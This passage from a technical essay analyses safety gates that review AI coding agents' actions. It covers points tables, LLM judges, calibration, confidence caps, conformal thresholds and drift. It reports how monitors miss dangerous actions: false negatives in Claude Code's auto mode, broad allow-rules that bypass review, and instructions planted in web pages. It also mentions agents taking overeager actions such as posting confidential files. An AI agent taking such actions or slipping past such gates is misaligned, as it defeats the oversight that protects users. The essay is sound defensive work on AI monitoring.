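| | Calibration error | 21.8% | 24.2% | 2.4% |
| Predict income above $50,000 | Ranking score | 0.814 | 0.813 | 0.854 |
| | Calibration error | 25.4% | 19.5% | 2.6% |
| Detect spam | Ranking score | 0.861 | 0.875 | 0.928 |
| | Calibration error | 33.4% | 29.5% | 11.7% |

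For rearrest, equal points rank people almost exactly as well as RiskSLIM's optimised points, which fits Dawes's argument that rough weights often work. But the probabilities predicted from equal points are off by about 22 percentage points on average, so a team that sets its threshold from expected losses has good reason to prefer RiskSLIM.

Proof that a points table is the best possible also helps with repairs. When a table performs badly, its designers often can't tell whether they chose poor points or set limits that were too strict. If the best possible table within those limits still performs badly, changing the points won't help, and the team needs another feature or a longer table. However, the search may not finish: in the comparison, which allowed up to 20 minutes per problem, it produced a proof for only two of the six data sets and was furthest from one on the spam data.

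Later work has made the method easier to use. *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models* (2019) describes a web tool for building medical scores with RiskSLIM. FasterRisk is a newer algorithm for building the same kind of table.

A learned table still needs labelled cases, and refitting it after a mistake can change several of its numbers. But when the table has five whole numbers, an engineer can quickly see every change and work out which combinations of features now fall on the other side of the threshold.

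### Does seeing the calculation help people notice mistakes?

A readable score might also help people review escalated actions, if seeing how the score was calculated made a wrong score easier to spot. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018).

The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. Some saw the calculation, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others. The researchers chose the models and apartments so that the predictions were almost always the same and only the presentation differed.

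People who saw the two-feature model's calculation were much better at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than people who used an eight-feature model without seeing its calculation. On average, participants would have done better by accepting the model's prices for ordinary apartments.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added the full amount for every bathroom. People who could see the calculation corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, both in the first experiment and in the second, which used lower prices.

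In the third experiment, participants estimated the price of every apartment before they saw the model. This time, seeing the calculation made no significant difference to how well they corrected the mistake. In the fourth experiment, the researchers went back to showing the model first, and again the people who saw the calculation were worse at correcting the mistake. When the researchers added a message pointing out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms, the difference essentially disappeared. They suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

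A gate could use the same remedy. Showing a tired reviewer the sentence "This command posts a file on a public site" would probably help more than listing five features and their points. The reviewer could still open the full calculation.

These results come from members of the public pricing apartments, so they may not apply to engineers who know their own systems. They also concern spotting a mistake during use, which is different from finding its cause afterwards. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a readable model very useful for finding the cause. They could see from its large bathroom weight which apartments it would misprice, and they designed their test cases accordingly. An engineer could examine a points table the same way, looking for dangerous actions that would score too low.

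### Do a judge's reasons explain its verdict?

An LLM judge can write a reason for each verdict, so a team doesn't need a second model to explain its verdicts. But the judge may write a plausible reason that had little to do with the verdict.

The judge in AgentTrust has to give a risk level first, then a verdict, a confidence figure and one or two sentences of reasoning. A language model writes its output in order, so the stated reasoning can't have influenced the verdict unless the model worked through the case beforehand. In the second stage of auto mode, the reasoning comes first and can affect the result, but the judge may still leave out something that influenced the result.

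Many false negatives come with no reasoning to read. In Anthropic's test of auto mode on real overeager actions, about four in ten false negatives came from the first stage, which gives only a one-word answer.

When a judge does give a reason, the team can test it by changing the action. Suppose a judge allows the confidential script and gives the user's request for debugging help as the reason. The team removes that request from the conversation and runs the judge again. If it still allows the post, the request wasn't necessary for the verdict. The team then replaces the well-known code-sharing site with an unfamiliar one. If the judge now blocks the post, the familiar site probably made the difference, and rewriting the criteria about users' requests would have been the wrong repair. The team should run each version several times, since the judge's answers can vary by chance.

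The same method could test Yang's explanation that the DeepSeek judge raised false alarms because it lacked information about the project. Yang suggests supplying that information in future work. If the false alarms then disappeared, the explanation would be much more convincing, and the team would also have a fix.

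## What a stated confidence means and why it may be capped

Many gates give a confidence as well as a reason with each verdict. AgentTrust reports a number between 0 and 1, and developers can ask an LLM judge for the same thing. Someone has to compare these numbers with what happened before 0.95 can be taken to mean, as most people will assume, that the gate is right 95 times out of 100. Some designers also set a confidence cap, a fixed upper limit that applies however strong the evidence is.

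### Why 65 points is not 65%

The branch deletion scored 65 in the invented points table. If the designer had doubled every weight and the threshold, the deletion would have scored 130 and the gate would have made the same decisions. The points rank actions by risk, but they have no fixed relation to how often those actions do harm.

A team can find that relation by looking at past outcomes. Suppose it labels 10,000 actions that the table has scored:

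| Score | Actions | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | 8,600 | 9 | 0.1% |
| 25 to 49 | 1,100 | 10 | 0.9% |
| 50 to 74 | 250 | 15 | 6% |
| 75 or more | 50 | 16 | 32% |

The table ranks actions well, because the share of dangerous ones rises with every band. But in the band that includes a score of 65 points, only about 6% of actions are dangerous.

Platt scaling turns such results into a probability for every score by fitting a curve:

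p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × score + b)))

This is a logistic regression with the score as its only feature, so a and b come from the labelled actions. Values of 0.08 for a and −7.5 for b suit the table above. With these values, the branch deletion has a 9% probability of danger, and the push to a named branch, which has 5 points, has a 0.08% probability. The confidential script and the documentation lookup both have 25 points, so each gets 0.4%. Platt scaling can't separate them, because a rising curve preserves the order of the scores, including ties.

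*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration separately from discrimination, which is how well confidence distinguishes successes from failures.

### How a low calibration error can mislead

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which Lee used to compare two scores. To calculate it, a team sorts actions into bins by stated probability and compares the average probability in each bin with the observed share:

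ECE = sum over bins of (actions in bin / all actions) × |stated − observed|

If the average scores in the four bands above were 10, 35, 60 and 85, and someone read them as percentages, the ECE would be about 14 percentage points. After Platt scaling it would be close to zero.

A useless gate can also have a low ECE. If 0.5% of actions are dangerous, a gate that gives every action a 0% probability of danger catches none of the dangerous ones, but its ECE is only half a percentage point. A gate that gives every action a 0.5% probability has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones.

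Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, criticise the measure for treating gaps between stated confidence and accuracy the same at every confidence level. Stating 55% when the true accuracy is 50% is a small mistake, but stating 99.9% when it is 95% means 50 times as many errors as the stated confidence implies. They propose a calibrated size ratio, which adds up 1 / (1 − confidence) for every wrong answer and divides by the total number of answers. Perfect calibration gives a ratio of about 1.

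Suppose a gate allows 10,000 actions and states that each is 99.99% likely to be safe. About one of them should be dangerous. If ten are, the ECE is 0.09 percentage points, which looks excellent, but the size ratio is 10. The size ratio is more useful for a gate, though it needs plenty of data, because a single error among 1,000 actions at 99.99% also gives a ratio of 10.

### Well calibrated but unable to choose

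*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) shows how far ranking and calibration can diverge. A small language model answered 10,705 test questions, nearly all about a supplied passage, and got 81% right. Several methods then estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. A program would release answers that scored above a threshold and send the rest to a person.

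One method was a linear probe, like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Another averaged the probabilities the model had assigned to the words of its answer. The other two in this table asked the model, either as a judge in a separate call or while it was answering.

| Source of the confidence | Ranking score | ECE | Share of answers released at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 62.1% |
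| Word probabilities | 0.80 | 0.11 | 15.4% |
| Model as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Figure stated with the answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% |

The two prompted methods had the lowest ECE of the four but were nearly useless for deciding what to release. Their confidence figures stayed close to the average accuracy. The judge gave only 13 distinct figures across all the answers and the self-assessment only eight, so there were few places to set a threshold.

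The probe was badly calibrated because it was too cautious, and Platt scaling cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.22 to 0.006. No similar correction could fix the prompted methods. Rescaling corrects calibration without changing the ranking, so a team choosing between two scores should compare their rankings first.

With the probe's threshold set for 95% accuracy, 43% of the answers sent to a reviewer were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. The study used one 2-billion-parameter model and included no agent actions. Alves and Vermeersch suggest training the same kind of probe on safety labels, but most teams lack the dangerous examples this would need.

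### Guard models and agent judges

Guard models tend to be overconfident, which is more worrying than being underconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues often found overconfidence when they tested nine of them on twelve sets of harmful and harmless text in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). The models' calibration got worse when someone disguised a harmful request with a jailbreak. These models judged text rather than actions, and guard models have changed since.

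A newer study, *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), covers agents, but it concerns their success rather than their safety. Language models read the full record of an agent's work and estimated how likely it was that the agent had completed its task. On a set of business tasks, where agents succeeded 39% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates had an ECE of 0.58 and a ranking score of 0.50, the same as guessing. On software repairs, where agents succeeded 73% of the time, the ECE was 0.20 and the ranking score was 0.57.

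King and colleagues improved a model's confidence estimates by having it break "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims, estimate the probability of each from the evidence and multiply the results. With the open model Qwen-3.8 27B, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on the business tasks from 0.49 to 0.13, but the ranking score only rose from 0.60 to 0.62. Some of the improvement may come from the multiplication itself, which lowers confidence for every long task, whether or not the agent did it well. For example, five claims at 95% each give 77%.

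The study also shows how false certainty can do harm. In one method, Qwen judged the same record ten times and the share of "yes" answers became the confidence, so ten "yes" answers meant 100%. King and colleagues scored each method by the average payoff from acting on its figures, across a range of penalties for a mistake. Never accepting the agent's work would score zero. On software repairs, asking Qwen once for a figure scored 0.27 and the ten votes scored −7.58, although their ECEs were similar, at 0.18 and 0.24. The likely cause is unanimous "yes" votes for failed work, because a user who acts on a figure of 100% accepts the work however large the penalty for a mistake.

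### NEXUS and its 128 test cases

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that combines hand-written rules with a calibrated score to check an agent's whole plan before any step runs. Nine rules and a scan for sensitive values, such as passwords, detect violations and grade their severity. A logistic regression also uses nine measurements, including the number of steps, the estimated cost and whether any step is irreversible, to estimate the probability that the plan is unsafe.

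The gate blocks any plan with two or more critical violations, whatever the probability. If a plan has exactly one, the gate blocks it when the probability is at least 75% and otherwise asks the user. If no rule matches, the gate also asks the user when the probability is 70% or more.

On 128 artificial test plans, the rules alone caught 97 of the 103 unsafe ones and stopped one of the 25 safe ones. Adding the score changed neither figure, but it moved 35 plans from "ask the user" to "block", which was the right label for all 35. The share of plans that got exactly the right response rose from 36.7% to 64.1%.

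Platt scaling reduced the score's ECE from 0.085 to 0.013. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve, reduced it from 0.085 to 0.012. Hossain and colleagues chose Platt scaling because they had only 60 plans to fit the curve, and a step function can fit noise in so small a sample.

These results are encouraging, but they can't show that the probabilities are accurate to within one or two percentage points. The 128 test plans were split into 15 bins, an average of fewer than nine per bin. By a rough calculation, even a perfectly calibrated score of this kind would usually have an ECE above 0.01 on so few plans by chance. The plans also came from nine templates, so the test plans resemble the training plans. And the stated sizes of the training, validation and test sets add up to 491, although the benchmark has only 428 plans. Removing the 300 training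 plans leaves exactly 128, so the test set may include the 63 plans used to choose thresholds.

The larger problem for anyone using the score is that about 80% of the test plans were unsafe. If only 0.5% of plans were unsafe, a stated confidence of 75% would correspond to a probability of about 0.4%. A team could still rank plans by score, but it would need its own labelled plans to find out what the scores mean.

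### AgentTrust's five fixed values

AgentTrust doesn't calculate its confidence from past outcomes. A short function looks up one of four values, and a fifth applies if the check fails:

| What the gate found | Stated confidence |
|---|---|
| A dangerous sequence across several actions | 0.97 |
| Both a risky text pattern and a broken rule | 0.95 |
| Only one of those two | 0.80 |
| Nothing | 0.60 |
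| The check itself failed | 0.30 |

The figure describes confidence in the verdict, so a harmless command that matches nothing gets "allow" with a confidence of 0.60. Confidence is capped at 0.97.

Yang says the constants are "calibrated empirically" on the 300-action benchmark, so that confidence rises with the strength of the evidence. That explains their order but doesn't show that verdicts with a stated confidence of 0.80 are right 80% of the time. Yang's published results also make some of the values hard to defend.

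The 0.97 has no support from the tests at all, because Yang tested every action alone and a dangerous sequence needs several.

The 0.60 confidence is almost certainly too low. On the 300 actions, the rules allowed 130 of the 133 safe ones. They gave 15 wrong verdicts, three of them on safe actions, so at most 12 unsafe actions were allowed. At least 130 of 142 "allow" verdicts were therefore right, or about 92%. Some of these actions may have matched a pattern and received 0.80 instead, but 0.60 would be accurate only if more than 100 of the safe actions had done so.

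The 0.95 has a different fault, which is that it stays constant while the chance that a stop is correct depends on how common dangerous actions are. On Yang's test, nearly half the actions were dangerous and the rules rarely flagged a safe one, so a stop was usually correct. If only 0.5% of actions were dangerous, the same error rates would make about 17% of stops correct. This figure is rough because Yang's false positives include warnings.

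The 0.30 is a signal to other software that the check failed and a person should look, not a probability. A separate "failed" field would send the same signal with less risk of someone averaging it with the other confidence scores.

None of this affects AgentTrust's own decisions, because the gate picks its verdict from the severity of the rules, not from the confidence. It becomes a problem if another program uses the confidence. For example, a company that accepted any verdict with a confidence above 0.90 and sent the rest to a person would block commands automatically but ask someone about every harmless one.

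### How many clean cases does 97% need?

A cap would be easier to defend if it were based on the amount of evidence. If a method has an error rate of e, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for e gives about 3/n, the highest error rate that is still plausible after n cases with no errors.

| Clean cases, no errors | Error rate could still be | Confidence the evidence supports |
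|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

So a team needs about 100 clean cases before it can safely claim 97%. AgentTrust's sequence detector has none, so this argument does not support its stated confidence of 0.97.

The same calculation is a reason not to use one cap for every rule. In the airline experiment by Reddy and colleagues, the cancellation rule was right in all 161 of its stops, which supports a confidence of about 98%. The baggage rule was right in two of 42, which supports about 5%. A cap of 0.97 would hold the cancellation rule slightly below the confidence its record supports, but would still allow the baggage rule a confidence far above 5%.

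The bound of 3/n is also pessimistic. After 100 clean cases, the best guess for the error rate is closer to 1% than to 3%. A team that already counts a missed danger as 50 times worse than a false alarm would be cautious twice if it also used the worst plausible error rate.

Labeling errors also limit how much confidence can be stated. If reviewers mislabel one action in fifty, no number of cases can show that a gate is right 99.9% of the time.

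### When the method itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), discuss calculations that give a tiny probability of disaster. They point out that the calculation may rest on a mistake, and that the chance of a mistake can be much larger than the probability it produced. The full probability has two parts:

P(danger) = P(danger if the method is sound) × P(sound) + P(danger if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

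This seems to be the strongest reason for some limit on stated confidence, because adding more of the usual test cases doesn't remove it. For example, 94% of AgentTrust's test verdicts were correct despite the fault that limited its early risk ratings.

The limit on confidence depends on whether the verdict is "dangerous" or "safe". Suppose there is a 2% chance that the method is flawed for a certain action, in which case its verdict carries no information and the chance of danger is just the base rate, 0.5%. Even if the method is never wrong when it is sound, confidence can't exceed about 98% for a verdict of "dangerous", but it can reach 99.99% for "safe", because an action still has a 99.5% chance of being safe when the method is flawed.

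A cap of 0.97 or 0.98 may therefore be sensible for "this is dangerous" and far too low for "this is safe". The difference between the suitable caps shrinks if someone is looking for the flaw, because more of the actions that reach it will be attacks. If half of them are, confidence in safety can't go above 0.99.

The 2% is invented, and the real figure would be hard to measure. A team could count how often past audits found a fault that affected verdicts, but that count would leave out the faults nobody has found.

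### What overconfidence costs in log loss

Another argument for a cap comes from log loss, the penalty that logistic regression minimises. If the true probability is p and the method states q, the average extra penalty is

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Stating a confidence of 0.999 when the true probability is 0.95 raises expected log loss by 0.148, about six times the 0.025 increase from stating 0.95 when the true probability is 0.99. A designer who can't tell which mistake the method is making might therefore prefer to cap its stated confidence at 0.95.

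But this argument supports adjusting the figure more than capping it. Suppose a method states 0.999, but the true probability is only 0.95 in some share of those cases. Capping the figure at 0.95 raises the average penalty by 0.046 in the cases where 0.999 was correct, so the cap reduces the total penalty only if more than about 24% of the cases are overconfident. At that share, the cap and the original figure do equally well, and stating 0.987, the average of the true probabilities, beats both. The team needs the same information to justify the cap as to find the better number.

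How much worse overconfidence is also depends on the penalty. The Brier score uses the squared difference, which is 0.0024 for the first mistake and 0.0016 for the second, so by that measure overconfidence is only one and a half times as bad.

A gate's actual losses follow neither formula. If a gate allows an action only when the stated confidence that it is safe is at least 0.98, it makes the same decision at 0.99 as at 0.999. When the true probability is 0.95, stating 0.99 makes the gate allow an action it should have stopped, and stating 0.999 instead does no further harm. A wrong answer at a confidence of exactly 1 makes both the log loss and Martin-Maroto and colleagues' size ratio infinite, so a method should never state complete certainty. That justifies capping confidence at a value such as 0.9999, but gives little reason to cap it at 0.97.

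### Do people give way to a figure near certainty?

A cap might also discourage reviewers from relying on the score alone. A person who sees "99.9% dangerous" may reject the action without reading it, while "95%" might leave room for doubt. Rabanser and colleagues warn that poor calibration leads users to trust an agent too much or to hand over work unnecessarily, but they tested agents, not the people using them.

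A figure of 95% might not make anyone read more carefully, because both figures sound like "almost certainly" and a reviewer who sees 95% with every prompt will soon ignore it. Reviewers also don't see the actions that the gate allows, so high confidence that an action is safe can mislead them only in a report or a log.

If the concern is that reviewers will believe false alarms, it is better to show them how often such alarms are right. "Nine of the last 20 actions like this were harmless" gives a reviewer more reason to look than a lower percentage. A team could test this by showing reviewers the same prompts with different figures and comparing how many planted mistakes they notice.

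### How a cap can switch the gate off

A cap on confidence in safety can stop the gate from approving anything. At the earlier cost ratio of 50 to 1, the gate should allow only actions that are more than about 98% likely to be safe. If confidence is capped at 95%, no action qualifies, and the gate sends everything to a person no matter how good the underlying score is.

If a gate's stated confidence cannot exceed c, automatic approval makes sense only when a false negative is less than c / (1 − c) times as bad as a false positive.

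| Highest confidence in safety | A false negative must be less than this many times as bad |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.97 | 32 |
| 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 999 |

The first row includes the 0.60 confidence that AgentTrust gives a command that matches nothing. Almost everyone would consider a deleted database more than 1.5 times as bad as an unnecessary prompt.

If 0.5% of actions are dangerous, an action is 99.5% likely to be safe before the gate evaluates it. A cap of 0.95 would then mean that an action with every sign of being harmless was ten times as likely to be dangerous as one picked at random.

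A team might respond by lowering the threshold until the gate approves a reasonable number of actions again. The two adjustments then cancel out, and neither figure can be taken literally.

Caps also create ties. If a gate scores 9,000 of the day's 10,000 actions above 0.95 and the cap lowers all those scores to 0.95, a team can't pick out the 100 least certain of the allowed actions for a spot check. The program can easily avoid this by keeping the original score for ranking and capping only the number it displays.

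Finally, a cap doesn't correct confidence values below it. The judges in the study by King and colleagues were badly overconfident about the business tasks, where agents succeeded 39% of the time. Lowering a stated 99% to 95% would still leave it 56 percentage points too high. The cap wouldn't change a stated 80%, which would be 41 points too high.

### Letting the evidence move the limit

Shrinkage pulls an estimate towards a starting value when there are few cases and lets go as they build up. If k of n past cases were dangerous, a simple version is

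estimate = (k + m × b) / (n + m)

The designer chooses a starting value b and a weight m, the number of imaginary cases that b counts for. Suppose b is 50% and m is 2. A rule that has matched 20 actions, all of them dangerous, gets an estimate of 95.5% instead of 100%. After 161 matches, all correct, the estimate is 99.4%. The estimate is capped at every stage, but the cap rises as the rule makes more correct matches.

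The same formula would have helped in the study of agent judges, where it would have turned ten unanimous votes into a stated confidence of 92%, but it wouldn't have corrected a judge that made the same mistake all ten times.

Shrinkage also works for safe actions if the starting value is the base rate. Suppose b is 0.5% and m is 200, so the gate starts each kind of action with an imaginary record of one dangerous run in 200. A kind that has then run 400 times without harm has an estimated danger of 0.17%, below the 2% threshold. However, a kind that did harm once in ten runs gets only 0.95% and also goes through, because the ten real runs can't outweigh the 200 imaginary ones. With m at 20, it gets 3.7% and the gate stops it. Someone has to choose m, and a team with enough data should test a few values.

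An interval shows the uncertainty separately from the estimate. An engineer who sees "about 1% dangerous, and possibly as much as 3%" can tell that more cases would help, which isn't clear from "3%" alone. But the gate has to use a single number. If it uses the upper end, each kind of action needs about 150 harmless runs before the gate will approve it at a ratio of 50 to 1. That may be reasonable for a new tool that can destroy data, but for a command that only lists files, it means about 150 unnecessary prompts.

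### Setting the threshold without a probability

Conformal methods guarantee a maximum error rate without interpreting individual scores. Suppose a team has 19 past dangerous actions, each with a risk score from the gate. A new dangerous action from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a one in 20 chance of scoring lowest. If the gate stops everything that scores at least as high as the lowest of the 19, it will miss a new dangerous action at most 5% of the time.

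This works for both points tables and trained classifiers, whether or not their scores are calibrated. It needs examples of dangerous actions, and if the scores don't separate dangerous actions from safe ones well, the gate will stop many safe actions to meet the guarantee.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 examples the team might have had. With any one set, there is a 38% chance that the true false negative rate is above 5%. The earlier calculation for testing a gate called for 59 dangerous actions because that many give 95% confidence that the team's own gate has a false negative rate of at most 5%.

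Alves and Vermeersch chose their thresholds without such a guarantee. They set the threshold of one trained method for 97% accuracy, but it reached 94.2% on held-out answers, so its error rate was nearly double what they intended.

*Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a system that learns as it works. The system adjusts an AI model's verdicts using earlier human answers. It sends a case to a person if the adjusted confidence falls below a threshold, which it recalculates as answers come in. The guarantee covers the combined decisions of the model and the person at every step. On four datasets from language, vision, driving and robotics, the system asked people 25% to 81% fewer questions than the methods it was compared with.

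By default, the guarantee limits the share of all decisions that are wrong. If 0.5% of actions are dangerous, a gate that allows everything is wrong only 0.5% of the time and meets a target of 1%. Before using the method as a gate, a team would have to apply the target to dangerous actions alone or give each missed dangerous action more weight than other errors.

Zhang and colleagues also assume that the person always gives the right answer and that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. But Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands, so a gate trained on their answers would learn to treat most such commands as safe.

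## What happens when the actions change

Calibration curves, conformal thresholds and published error rates describe how a gate performed on past actions. They are a good guide to its future performance only if the new actions resemble the old ones. Drift is a change over time that makes earlier settings wrong, whether in the actions, in what they mean or in the gate itself.

### Three kinds of change

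Agents can start taking new kinds of action. Suppose a company gives its coding agent a tool for renting cloud servers. The invented points table from earlier has no feature for spending money, so a $20,000 order gets 25 points for reaching outside the project and goes through without review. A logistic regression with the same five features has the same gap. An LLM judge may well flag the order as dangerous, because its training data probably included plenty about cloud bills, but nobody has measured its error rate on purchases.

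The share of dangerous actions can also change while each action looks the same as before. Suppose attackers begin planting instructions in web pages that the agents read, and the base rate rises from 0.5% to 2%. If the dangerous actions are of the same kinds as before, the gate's false positive and false negative rates stay the same, but its probabilities are now too low. In the earlier sample of 10,000 scored actions, 0.9% of those with 25 to 49 points were dangerous. At the new base rate about 3.6% would be, which is above the 2% threshold for a cost ratio of 50 to 1, so the gate should start stopping them. A points table with a fixed threshold of 50 will keep allowing them. A trained classifier with a fixed threshold has the same problem. Elkan's correction fixes it by multiplying all the odds by about four, and works equally well on a points table that Platt scaling has turned into probabilities,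 but someone first has to notice that the base rate has changed.

A change is hardest to detect when the action looks the same but has a different effect. Suppose a team connects its main branch to a system that publishes every update to the live website. The command for pushing to that branch stays the same, but it now affects every customer. The points table gives it the same score as before, and a classifier that works from the command gives it the same probability. Retraining on the old log would reinforce the error, because the log contains hundreds of harmless pushes. Both gates need a new input that records whether pushing to the branch updates the live website.

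### Allow-rules that pile up

A hand-coded gate's behavior can change even if its designers never edit it. Claude Code's users can write allow-rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were the very broad kind mentioned earlier, which permit almost any code.

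These figures count users rather than actions, so they don't show how many actions skip review. The effect could still be large. Suppose a gate misses 17% of the dangerous actions it reviews. If users' rules exempt 10% of dangerous actions from review, 25% of all dangerous actions get through. If the rules exempt 30%, 42% get through, even though the gate's miss rate on the actions it reviews is still 17%.

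For this reason, auto mode ignores the broadest rules: those that allow any shell command, any program in languages such as Python or Ruby, or package managers' run commands. Anthropic concedes that any such list will be incomplete. The list is itself hand-coded, so someone will have to extend it when developers start using a new language.

### A spam rule that expired in 2010

SpamAssassin, an open-source email filter, adds points to a message for each rule it matches and, by default, marks the message as spam if the total reaches 5. One rule added points for a date in 2010 or later, because such a date was a sensible sign of forgery when developers wrote the rule.

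Uhlar (2008) complained in a bug report, *DATE_IN_FUTURE_96_XX overlaps with FH_DATE_PAST_20XX*, that FH_DATE_PAST_20XX and another rule for future dates counted the same fault twice. In November 2008 Lee Maguire commented that FH_DATE_PAST_20XX would begin matching legitimate mail in 14 months. The developer Justin Mason corrected the rule in June 2009 but forgot to copy the correction into the stable version that people were using.

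On 1 January 2010 the rule began to match nearly all new mail. The project's official warning, *NOTICE* (O'Shea, 2010), put the penalty at up to 3.6 points. In his blog post *SAY2K10 Doh* (2010), Mason explains that the penalty in effect lowered the threshold from 5 points to 1.5. For the first 13 hours of the year, 2% of legitimate mail went to spam. The developers of a later version aimed for a rate 50 times lower, about one false positive in 2,500 legitimate messages, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file*.

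People wrote the rule, and an algorithm chose its weight. In the procedure described in Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, about 15 volunteers sorted roughly a million of their own emails by hand, and software then searched for the weights that classified the most emails correctly. Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* lists two search methods the project has used: a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies sets of weights and keeps the best, and a perceptron, a very simple neural network. The project did this work infrequently because it took so long.

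In mail from before 2010, a date of 2010 or later was strong evidence of spam, so a high weight fitted the data well. The algorithm could not have learned from any amount of that mail that such dates would stop indicating spam once 2010 began. Mason wanted to stop the algorithm from giving so many points to a simple rule unless a person had vetted the rule.

The case also supports readable rules, because Maguire could predict the month of the failure from one line of code, which nobody could have done from the parameters of a neural network. The project then failed to deliver the correction. Even the corrected rule would start to fail in 2020, since it matched any year from then onwards, though Mason expected it to be obsolete by that time.

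### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the Epic Sepsis Model, a trained classifier, to warn staff about patients at risk. The first version, from 2018, was a form of logistic regression. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case.

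| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them.

The extra alerts must have come from a change in the patients who were there, and COVID-19 is the obvious candidate. Hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, which left them with sicker patients on average. But the absence of healthier patients alone would not have increased the number of alerts, and it would have raised the share of patients with an alert to only about 14%. Wong and colleagues didn't check whether the alerts were correct, so many of them may have been. The study shows how quickly a fixed threshold can produce an unmanageable number of alerts. A hand-coded score based on fever and fast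 breathing would probably have done the same.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found that it did better than the first version at all four. But even after local adjustment, the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 out of 100 at one system and 37 at another, so a threshold copied from another hospital could be badly wrong from the start. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

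Slower changes can also make a classifier less accurate over time. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. For every 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, the model missed about one more case and raised about seven more false alarms than it had for patients from the training period.

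### When the provider replaces the judge

An LLM judge can change overnight, even if the actions and the written policy stay the same, because the provider has replaced the underlying model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes three possible effects: all the scores may move up or down together, the new model may weigh the criteria differently, or it may use fewer distinct scores. A team can correct the first by moving its threshold. If the criteria are weighed differently, no threshold can restore the old ranking, and if there are fewer distinct scores, the team has fewer thresholds to choose from.

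A model's verdicts can shift greatly from one version to another. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared reviews of the same scientific papers by different versions of the same models. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini. Running the same version again changed the verdict on at most five papers, so chance explains little of the fall.

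Newer judges aren't always stricter. In the essay-marking tests of *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the judge's severity moved 45 points in one direction from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then 133 points in the other from 4.5 to 4.6. Upgrades don't always make a judge more accurate, either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Yang, Hou and Yang compared neighbouring sizes of one model and successive releases of another, and found a robust gain in only one step, between two small models.

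A gate's verdicts may change less than verdicts on papers, because accepting a paper is much more a matter of opinion than erasing a database. But the team may not know that anything has changed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) documents a model that behaved differently under the same name. Even an announced replacement makes old measurements doubtful. Anthropic measured auto mode's 17% false negative rate with a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

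### Blocked actions never show their outcome

Developers can respond to drift by retraining on recent actions, but the gate determines which outcomes they can observe. They don't find out whether a blocked action would have done harm. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains this problem, known as the selective labels problem, with bank loans. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends them the money.

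Suppose a new cleanup command deletes something important on one of its first two runs. A classifier retrained on those outcomes rates the command as very risky, and the gate blocks it from then on. The command may do harm only once in 1,000 runs, but its record will stay at one in two because it never runs again. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes this loop as a structural limit of any gate that learns from the actions it lets through. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can end arbitrarily far from the right model, even when nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model.

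The same gap in the data makes it harder to choose a replacement. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from decisions made under the old one. If the old gate blocked every force push, you can't tell from its log how much harm a more permissive gate would do.

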